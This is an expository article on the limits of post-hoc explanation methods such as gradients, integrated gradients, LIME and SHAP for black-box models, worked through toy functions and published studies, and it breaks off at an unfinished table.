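# The limits of post-hoc explanations of black-box models, and how opaque systems are specified and tested instead

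## What do post-hoc explanation methods compute?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's output, generated by a separate procedure. It may be a heat map over an image, a short rule, or a list of scores, one per input feature. Researchers designed these procedures for black-box models, whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow, either because the owner keeps the model closed or because it has too many parts. The best-known methods appeared between 2013 and 2018, many of them in work on image and text classifiers.

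Mathematically, the black box is a function f. A user supplies an input x, which is a list of feature values, such as an applicant's income and age or the brightness of every pixel in an image. The model returns a number f(x), such as a probability of default or a score for the class "gazelle". Some explanation methods need only these queries. Others need the gradient of f or the contents of its internal layers, so only someone who has the model itself can run them.

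Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, distinguishes post-hoc methods from models simple enough to reason about directly, such as a linear formula or a shallow decision tree. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But a linear model is not always simple enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can be expected to take in a formula with hundreds or thousands of contributing features.

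The other way is to leave the model opaque and test it. Engineers write a specification, a checkable statement of what the system must do, on which inputs and how reliably. They then qualify the system by showing with evidence that it meets its specification for a stated use. This broad sense of "qualify" is the useful one for a machine-learning model. In aviation, the word also has a narrower sense, in which engineers qualify a software tool by showing that they can rely on its output without checking it separately.

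Applying explanation methods to a simple function helps show what they compute, because anyone can check the results against the function itself. One such function is f = 2a − 3b + 1, which outputs 7 for the input a = 3, b = 0. In this example, both features average 1 in the data, so the output at the average point is 0.

### Methods that use the gradient

The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one measures how fast the output changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. In the example, the gradient is (2, −3), the list of coefficients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to image classifiers by taking the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and drawing the results as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map.

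Raw gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offered a reason. They moved from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it, and the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this n times and average:

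SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + noise)

Noise of 10–20% of the image's brightness range gave the best-looking results, and using more than 50 samples changed little. On the linear example, SmoothGrad gives (2, −3) again because the slope is the same everywhere. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps for everyday photographs by plotting absolute values, but doing so in the linear example gives (2, 3), which no longer shows that b pushes the output down.

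Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. It needs a convolutional network, in which layers of small filters scan the image and produce grids called feature maps, each recording where some visual pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in a late layer, and average it over all positions to get one weight per map. They then add up the maps using those weights and set negative totals to zero, leaving only the regions that count in favour of the class. For the networks they used, the result was a 14 × 14 grid, which they enlarged to the size of the image when they wanted finer detail. Grad-CAM can't be applied to the two-feature example, because that model has no convolutional layer.

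All of these gradients are local, and a gradient can be near zero for a feature that mattered a great deal, if the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with this by bringing in a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images they suggest a black picture. The method walks in a straight line from x′ to x, accumulates the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

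IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. With the average point (1, 1) as the baseline, feature a gets (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 and feature b gets (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, the same method gives (6, 0). Feature b now gets zero because its value equals its baseline. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect in images. If black is coded as zero, a map that multiplies gradients by pixel values will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognised the ball. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such choices and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want researchers to report the baseline along with the scores, which seems right even for a function with two terms.

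### Methods that switch features on and off

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs only queries. It builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near one input, in these steps:

1. Break the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies (perturbations) by removing random pieces, for instance by greying out patches.
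3. Query f on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight that falls with its distance from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
5. Fit a linear model g to the answers, minimising Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² with a limit on how many pieces g may use.

The coefficients of g are the explanation, and their meaning depends on step 1. If g takes the raw values of a and b, fitting it to the example gives (2, −3). If g takes "present" or "absent" as its inputs, and an absent feature reverts to its average, the fit gives (4, 3). So LIME can return either the gradient's scores or those of integrated gradients with the average point as baseline, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which kind they are.

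Galinkin describes a result that also links LIME to gradient methods. A variant of LIME for continuous data has the same expected output as SmoothGrad if both draw their noise from the same Gaussian distribution.

SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The players here are the features. Let v(S) be the average output of f when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data. (There are two ways to let them vary, which disagree when features are correlated.) The score of feature i is its average effect on v when it joins, over all sets S that lack it:

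φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of features, and the factorials give the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. The example has two orders. Starting from the average output of 0, fixing a = 3 raises the expected output to 4, and then fixing b = 0 raises it to 7. In the reverse order, fixing b raises it to 3 and then fixing a raises it to 7, so a contributes 4 and b contributes 3 in both orders.

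The exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software usually samples subsets instead. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if one drops its penalty on complexity and weights the copies by a specific function of how many features are present, rather than by distance. They also proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof assumes a definition of "missing", so it does not determine which v to use.

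### Rules and counterfactuals

Two other methods explain a classification without scoring features. Suppose the example model outputs "yes" whenever f is above zero, so its output for the input (3, 0) is "yes".

An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, and most inputs that satisfy it get the same label. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes anchors by their coverage and precision. Coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule, and precision is the share of those inputs that get the same label as the original input. Here, "a is at least 2 and b is at most 1" is an anchor with perfect precision, since f is always at least 2 in that region.

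A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets the other label. If only one feature can change, the smallest change that turns the yes into a no is raising b by just over 7/3. If both can change, the nearest boundary point is about 1.94 away. The nearest counterfactual is useful because every input closer than that must share the original label. Günther and colleagues note that practical algorithms do not find it. They search locally and return some point with the other label, which does not guarantee that the points in between keep the original label.

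| Method | What it needs | Result for f at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad | gradients | (2, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | gradients | (4, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | gradients | (6, 0) |
| LIME on raw values | queries | (2, −3) |
| LIME on present/absent, averages for absent | queries | (4, 3) |
| SHAP | queries and background data | (4, 3) |
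| Anchor | queries and background data | a ≥ 2 and b ≤ 1 |
| Counterfactual, one feature | queries | raise b by just over 7/3 |

SHAP and integrated gradients give feature b a score of +3, even though raising b lowers the output. The score is positive because the model penalises high b and this input's b is below average, which raises the output relative to a typical input. A loan applicant who read +3 as advice to increase b would hurt their application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) warn against this inference for attributions in general in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, and it fails here even in the most favourable case.

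For a linear model, at least, the reader can recover the true coefficients by dividing each score by the feature's difference from its baseline, which gives 4/2 = 2 and 3/(−1) = −3. This fails when a feature equals its baseline value. At b = 1, for example, the score would be zero whatever the coefficient.

### Completeness, linearity and what they guarantee

The scores 4 and 3 sum to 7, the gap between the output and the average output. This property is completeness:

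Σ φᵢ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Other papers call completeness efficiency or local accuracy. The gradient lacks it, because its entries add up to 2 − 3 = −1 instead of 7. SHAP has it for any model, because the individual steps along each ordering add up to the whole difference. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models uses the intercept, here 1, as the starting value, which would give an output of 8. The starting value has to be the average output, here 0. For integrated gradients, completeness follows from the chain rule, because the gradient along the path adds up to the total change between its ends. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that completeness holds for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, but Bilodeau and colleagues, citing later work, report that this is false in general. It does hold for functions that are continuously differentiable everywhere.

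Linearity comes in two forms. Sundararajan and colleagues require that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues use a condition on additive models, which have the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so that no feature's effect depends on another feature. In such a model, a feature's attribution must equal the one it would get if its own term were the entire model.

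Together, that condition and completeness determine the scores for an additive model. A one-feature model has only one score, which completeness fixes, so feature i must receive fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, so both give these scores for additive models, even when the fᵢ are nonlinear. One explanation gives only one point on each curve fᵢ, relative to the curve's average, so tracing the whole curve requires explanations for many inputs.

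Günther and colleagues cite an earlier guarantee that LIME recovers linear functions. If the black box is linear, a linear surrogate on the raw values can match it exactly, as long as the samples vary enough and the penalty does not shrink the coefficients. The plain gradient and the output together also determine a linear function. For example, if the slopes are 2 and −3 and the value at (3, 0) is 7, the intercept must be 1. But Günther and colleagues observe that guarantees of this kind exist only for simple functions, which hardly anyone needs explained.

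A post-hoc explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation agrees with the model near one input. They note that a feature can matter there but not overall, or the reverse. LIME users can roughly check local faithfulness by measuring how much the surrogate's predictions differ from the model's on the sampled copies of the input.

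Their best-known example shows why an explanation shouldn't be judged by how convincing it looks. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. It was a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. Using the classifier on posts from elsewhere would involve distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and those it receives in use, and the 94% figure would be a poor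 guide to its accuracy there.

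## What goes wrong when the model is not linear?

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so an explanation method can recover them from whichever inputs it samples. A non-linear model's slopes change with the input, so two correct procedures can return very different scores for the same output. Functions of one or two variables are enough to show this, and they are simple enough to check by hand.

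### Saturation

A function saturates when it levels off, so that raising an input further no longer changes the output. One example is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z), a standard component of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises with x until both reach 1, and then it stays at 1.

At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but integrated gradients with baseline 0 gives a score of 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1. SHAP with the same baseline also gives 1, because completeness requires the scores to add up to f(2) − f(0) and there is only one feature.

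Both scores are correct. The 0 means that a small change in x would not change the output, and the 1 means that moving x from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. But readers can easily confuse them. Suppose x is a loan applicant's savings, and the bank's model gives no further credit for savings above 1. The applicant would be wrong to conclude from the 0 that savings played no part, or from the 1 that saving more would help.

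Each method's score also depends on its settings. In SmoothGrad, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never moves a copy of the input below 1, so the score stays at 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1, where the function rises, and the score becomes 0.16. The integrated gradients score drops from 1 to 0 if the baseline moves from 0 to 1.5, because the function is flat between 1.5 and 2.

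### Interaction

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The simplest case is the product a·b. At the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, whichever feature SHAP switches on first adds nothing, because the other is still 0, and the second adds 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. For the average, (a + b)/2, each feature adds ½ in either order, so each again gets ½.

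The explanations are identical, but setting a to 0 reduces the product to 0 and the average only to ½. A third function, min(a + b, 1), is the saturating function with a + b in place of x. Its features also get ½ each, but setting a to 0 leaves its output at 1.

| At (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | a·b | (a + b)/2 | min(a + b, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
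| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Gradient | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Output after setting a to 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Interaction index | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Completeness holds in all three columns, so a reader can't use it to tell the functions apart. Unlike the output of an additive model, the product's output of 1 comes from a and b jointly, and any method that scores single features has to use some rule to split it between them. The gradient does distinguish the three functions. However, its zeros for the third would suggest that neither feature matters, even though setting both to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

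One reply is to give the pair a score of its own. With v(S) again standing for the output when only the features in S keep their actual values, the interaction index of a and b is

v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅)

The interaction between two features is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It is positive when each feature has more effect with the other present, and negative when either can stand in for the other. In models with more features, the Shapley interaction index averages this difference over the possible sets of other features that are present.

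Including interaction terms makes an explanation longer, since twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes experiments in which Bordt and von Luxburg used Shapley values with interaction terms to recover additive models. The method estimated two-way effects precisely but could only detect that higher-order effects were present.

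Stopping at pairs also leaves ambiguity about three-way interactions. For example, a·b·c and ½(ab + bc + ca) − (a + b + c)/6 both return 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). With zeros as the baseline, both give every feature a Shapley value of ⅓ and every pair an interaction index of ½. But setting a to 0 changes the first function's output to 0 and the second's to 1/6. Pair scores are sufficient if the model contains no three-way interactions, but someone who can't read the model usually doesn't know whether it does.

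### Curvature

LIME fits a straight line to the black box near one input, and the user has to decide how near. The function f(x) = x³ − x shows how much the result can depend on that choice. Its slope is −1 at x = 0 but becomes positive beyond a distance of about 0.58 on either side.

Suppose LIME spreads its copies evenly over a wide range and gives a copy z the weight exp(−z²/σ²), where σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The weights then form a bell curve with variance σ²/2, and the best-fitting line has the slope

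average(z · f(z)) / average(z²) = average(z⁴) / average(z²) − 1 = 3σ²/2 − 1

where the averages use the weights. The sign changes at a width of about 0.82.

| Width σ | Fitted slope | Share of the variation in f that the line captures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.985 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.625 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 5 | 51% |

Each slope is the best available for its own neighbourhood. But someone who sees only "0.5" would wrongly conclude that a small increase in x raises the output.

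Default settings do not solve this. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, use what they describe as LIME's standard width, 0.75√d for d features. If x is the only feature, that width gives a slope of −0.16 in the example. If the model also takes a second feature and ignores it, the width grows to 1.06 and the slope becomes 0.69. So adding a feature that the model ignores can reverse the sign of the slope for a feature that it uses. In an earlier version of their study, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), Carmichael and Scheirer list the kernel width among the settings that users can adjust until the explanation looks right to them. The best setting depends on the shape of the black box, which is what the user is trying to find out.

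The last column of the table suggests a partial remedy: reporting how well the line fits. In *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, Slack (2022) shows two LIME explanations of one input that differ because one used 200 altered copies and the other 2,000. His versions of LIME and SHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, report the fit and give each feature a range of plausible scores. They also separate two sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the feature scores shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows, while uncertainty about the error settles at the surrogate's actual error, which is larger where the black box is non-linear.

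On four datasets, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the value they were estimating between 94.8% and 97.2% of the time. BayesSHAP's intervals were too narrow and contained it between 87.9% and 90.1% of the time. Slack describes a way to estimate how many copies a user needs for an interval of a given width. In his example, an interval 0.01 wide for one image takes 7,634 copies.

These intervals cover the coefficient of the best line at the chosen width. In the cubic example with σ = 1, more copies would tighten the interval around 0.5, but the slope at the input would still be −1. The user could detect this discrepancy only by checking the error estimate.

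Chugh and colleagues build on BayesLIME with a method called EAGLE, which chooses its copies instead of drawing them at random. At each step it queries the black box on the candidates with the highest value of

π(z) × zᵀVz

Here π(z) is the closeness weight and V describes how uncertain the surrogate's coefficients still are, so the method favours nearby copies that would most reduce that uncertainty. Each method was run repeatedly on the same inputs and scored by the overlap between the top five features from different runs, where 1 means identical lists. EAGLE scored between 0.775 and 0.861 on six datasets, against 0.645 to 0.772 for LIME. Tilia, a 2025 method that replaces the line with a small decision tree and can therefore follow some curves, did better than EAGLE on one dataset, and a LIME variant called GLIME did better on another. EAGLE was also slower than LIME, taking 8.2 seconds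 rather than 0.11 to produce an explanation from 500 queries on criminal-justice data.

These gains make explanations more repeatable, but not necessarily more faithful. Any method that fitted the cubic at width 1 with enough copies would return 0.5 on every run and get a perfect score for stability. The theoretical guarantee for EAGLE doesn't establish faithfulness to a nonlinear model either. Chugh and colleagues prove that the estimated coefficients approach the true ones, but they assume that the black box is linear apart from random noise.

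### Tests with a known right answer

Hand-picked functions show that these failures can happen. To measure how often they happen, researchers need models whose true feature contributions they know.

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 such models, each with between 2 and 1,024 features. Each model was a sum of terms, and each term was a formula in up to three features, built from operations such as products, logarithms and powers. They let five explainers query the models, including LIME, SHAP and SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features. They measured the cosine distance between the true contributions and the explained ones, which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

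When features interact, a single feature has no separate contribution to compare its score with. The researchers therefore added up the scores of all features that shared a term, directly or through other terms, and compared the totals. This test is lenient, since an explainer that split the contribution of a·b equally between a and b would pass.

Even so, the error of every explainer grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best. LIME failed to produce any explanation for 61% of the models, compared with 9% for SHAP. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features rose, but only because the large models it could handle were simpler.

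The errors that Carmichael and Scheirer found for SHAP seem to come from estimation. Shapley values for a sum of terms are the sums of the Shapley values for each term, and completeness holds within every term. Exact Shapley values, computed by drawing absent features from the background data regardless of the present ones, would therefore make no error in this test, however many features interact. But their software sampled subsets of features and summarised the background data in 100 points. Their worked example is consistent with estimation error. For the formula x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, SHAP had an average cosine distance of 0.49, although all the terms belong to one group and completeness should have fixed the group's total. The last term grows without limit as x₁ approaches 0, so a small background sample probably gave a poor estimate of the average output.

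The test may also somewhat understate LIME's accuracy. The researchers converted each LIME coefficient into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's value, which works for a straight line through the origin but not for a curve. For x² at x = 3, even if LIME found the tangent's exact slope of 6, this method would give 6 × 3 = 18, when the true contribution is 9. A user who reads LIME scores as contributions makes the same mistake, so the result is still relevant to practice.

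Carmichael and Scheirer then trained additive models on four real datasets. SHAP's average distance never exceeded 0.05, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. But the worst LIME explanation for a model of Boston house prices gave several features the wrong sign. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the worst explanation from every method, including SHAP, gave at least a few features the wrong sign. Ordinary neural networks have more interactions than these models did, and Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does poorly on additive models should not be expected to do well on a black box. An explainer that does well on additive models could still fail on others.

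A newer comparison uses a model that people might deploy. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained models on 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey to identify who has had a heart attack. One was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a curve for each feature and a term for each of some selected pairs of features, so anyone with the model can calculate exactly how much each feature matters overall. The researchers then treated this model as a black box, ran KernelSHAP (the sampling version of SHAP) and LIME on it, and compared the resulting feature rankings with the exact one.

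Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of feature pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. LIME's τ stayed near 0.63 no matter how many samples it had.

| Method | Samples | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | any number tested | about 0.626 | 81% |

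LIME's top ten features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true top ten (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one). This means LIME found about six of the ten and missed about four. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say it missed roughly half, which is a slight overstatement.

KernelSHAP's steady improvement suggests that its main problem was too few samples. An obvious candidate for explaining LIME's plateau is its use of a straight-line surrogate for a model made of curves. The coding of the data may also have contributed, because LIME received categories as whole numbers, and a slope across arbitrary codes has little meaning. The study compares rankings over the whole population, so it does not show how often the explanation for one person was wrong.

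The readable model was about as accurate as the best of the other nine, scoring 0.843 against 0.844 on the standard measure of how well a model separates cases from non-cases. For this survey, an analyst could therefore have used the readable model and had exact explanations.

### Why the methods disagree

People who use these tools rarely have a correct explanation to check against, and many compare several methods instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly worked with explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

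Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position. They applied such measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that the explanations often disagreed across types of model and data. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

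Explanations can disagree even when they are all correct. For the linear function 2a − 3b + 1, the gradient gives (2, −3) and SHAP gives (4, 3). These differ on the top feature and on the sign of b, so their feature agreement for k = 1 is zero, yet both are exact. One interviewee described a similar conflict over a refused loan. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other, and the interviewee would trust the prediction only with the first. Both explanations could have been correct, as with b, if the model penalises bankruptcies and this applicant had fewer than average.

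*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives a general explanation of such conflicts. It shows that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all approximate the black box locally with a simpler function. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and in the loss, the measure of error they minimise. In the saturation example, the gradient uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood of x = 2, where the function is flat. Integrated gradients uses the line from the baseline to the input, and the function rises along half of that line.

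The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood. For the cubic, a line with slope −0.985 fits well at width 0.1 and badly at width 1. (Stronger theorems limit what any such explanation can reveal about a complex model.) The paper recommends choosing the method that is most faithful to the black box in the neighbourhood of interest. That seems right, but the user must first decide which changes to the input matter. An applicant who could save a little more money needs a narrow neighbourhood, while an auditor comparing rich applicants with poor ones needs a wide one.

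*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, and lets the developer control how much they disagree. The paper takes no position on whether the explanations are valid, and treats them as one signal among others for checking a model. Agreement alone would be weak evidence of validity. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly on a·b, (a + b)/2 and min(a + b, 1), but a reader with both explanations still can't tell what happens when a is missing.

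## Can any explanation method work for every model?

Particular methods failed on the cubic and the product a·b at particular settings, so a better method might still explain them. Several theorems limit how much better a method could be. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a reader using scores from a large class of attribution methods may do no better than guessing when predicting how a model will respond to a change in its input. Günther and colleagues prove that many explanations, including rules and counterfactuals, do little to narrow down which model produced them.

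### Reading an attribution as a test

People usually consult an attribution because they have a question about the model. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score, or a developer whether a classifier ignores a feature it should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues treat each such question as a hypothesis test, where F₀ is the set of models for which the answer is "no" and F₁ is the set for which it is "yes". Someone who sees the attribution but not the model answers the question by some rule, which may be randomized.

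Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

specificity = the lowest probability of answering "no", over all models in F₀

sensitivity = the lowest probability of answering "yes", over all models in F₁

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem states that for every attribution method that is complete and linear, and for every rule,

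specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, no way of reading its scores can guarantee better results than guessing. Linearity here is the condition on additive models. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

A function of one variable shows the problem. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, such as a uniform spread from about −1.34 to 1.34. The output is 0 and the average output is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Since x is the only input, completeness makes its score the output minus the average output, or 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. But the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, so raising x slightly raises the output.

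For a linear model, dividing the score by the feature's distance from its baseline recovered the true slope. Here it gives −0.6, which has the wrong sign. The straight line 0.6 − 0.6x would produce exactly the same explanation:

| At x = 1 | x² − x | 0.6 − 0.6x |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 |
| Average output on the baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attribution | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Slope | +1 | −0.6 |

A reader who has only the first three rows cannot work out the fourth. To raise the output, they would have to lower x for the line and raise it for the quadratic, so the same advice cannot be right for both.

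The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy this condition. The theorem also assumes that the baseline gives some probability to inputs outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

The proof then goes roughly as follows:

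1. Pick an additive model from F₀ and another from F₁. Whether a model belongs to F₀ or F₁ depends only on what it does near x.
2. By linearity and completeness, the score of feature i in each model is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the baseline.
3. Change fᵢ far from x. This moves the average, and therefore the score, without affecting anything near x. If a tenth of the baseline lies far away, for example, raising fᵢ by 10 there lowers the score by 1.
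4. In this way, give both models the same chosen score for every feature.
5. The reader now sees identical attributions and answers "yes" with the same probability p for both. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p.

The proof does not depend on the details of SHAP or integrated gradients, so a new method with the same two properties would have the same limitation. More computation would not help, because the proof already assumes exact scores.

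Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know which change to their own features would improve the model's output. In the search for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the model responds to a given feature at all. For the quadratic, integrated gradients with the single baseline point 0 gives x a score of f(1) − f(0) = 0, so a developer might conclude that the model ignores x, even though its slope at x = 1 is 1.

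They also ran experiments on both tasks with trained neural networks and reported the results as ROC curves, which plot a test's sensitivity against its false alarm rate as the threshold for answering "yes" changes. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and a useful test's curve lies above it. These curves can be used to compare methods on the networks tested, but they do not give a single error rate that a user could apply to another model.

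### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. They report that this simple approach can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods. For the quadratic, two queries are enough to find the effect of a small increase from 1, since f(1) = 0 and f(1.1) = 0.11. Answering an applicant's question about income takes a few more queries, one for each income they could realistically reach.

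Before querying a model directly, the user has to decide which features may change, over what range, and what counts as a change in the output. Attribution methods depend on similar choices, but they make them through the baseline or the kernel width, where a user may not notice them. SHAP and LIME also query the model, often thousands of times, but they compress the outputs into one score per feature, while direct querying uses them to answer the user's question.

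The number of queries an auditor needs depends on the question. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate what share of the permitted changes raise the output. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 random queries are enough for an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Finding the best possible change, or being certain that no permitted change lowers the output, can require trying every combination of feature values. With ten values per feature, that takes 10,000 queries for four features and 10²⁰ for twenty.

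Random queries can easily miss rare exceptions. If one in a million permitted changes lowers the output, 18,400 random queries have about a 2% chance of including such a change. Learning about a complicated function from a limited number of examples is therefore still difficult with direct querying. The advantage of direct querying is that the user knows what the results measure.

### Explanations that leave every possibility open

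Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution answers a particular question, while Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation provides any information at all. Günther and colleagues start from the conjecture that if useful local explanations exist for every input of a model, the model must already be simple.

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that its model's output was 0.4. Many models could have produced that output. If the bank also gives an explanation, the applicant can rule out every model that would have led to a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining set of models is less complex than the set that fit the output alone.

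Counting models wouldn't work as a measure of complexity, since both sets are usually infinite. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the data.
2. Toss a coin for each, and label it +1 or −1.
3. Find the function in the set that fits the labels best, meaning the one with the highest average of label × output.
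4. Repeat many times and average the best values.

For outputs between −1 and 1, the highest score is 1. With n = 2, a set that contains a function for every possible pair of outputs scores 1. The set of constant functions scores ½, because a constant can fit two equal labels perfectly but gets 0 on two opposite ones. A set with only one function scores 0, because its agreement with the labels averages out to 0 over many coin tosses.

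Explanations that exclude only a few odd cases don't count under this measure. A decision tree outputs a constant within each region, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundaries. Learning that the gradient is zero at an input rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit noise just as well as before. An "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful to what the model computes, but it doesn't count either, because it excludes nothing.

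Linear functions are the favourable case. The output and the gradient together determine the function, so the set shrinks to one member and its complexity falls to 0. Now allow functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line but may wiggle. One example is

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, and on a graph of ordinary size the two would look the same. But the slope of f is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. A gradient measured at one input therefore depends almost entirely on the sine term.

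Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for such functions. They take the function that best fits the random labels while giving the right output at the input, then bend it within a tiny region around the input until its gradient matches the explanation. The region can be small enough to avoid all n sample points, so the function fits the labels as well as before. Restricting the set to functions that match the explanation therefore does not reduce its ability to fit noise.

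They obtain similar results for other methods, and in each case also find conditions under which the explanation becomes informative:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
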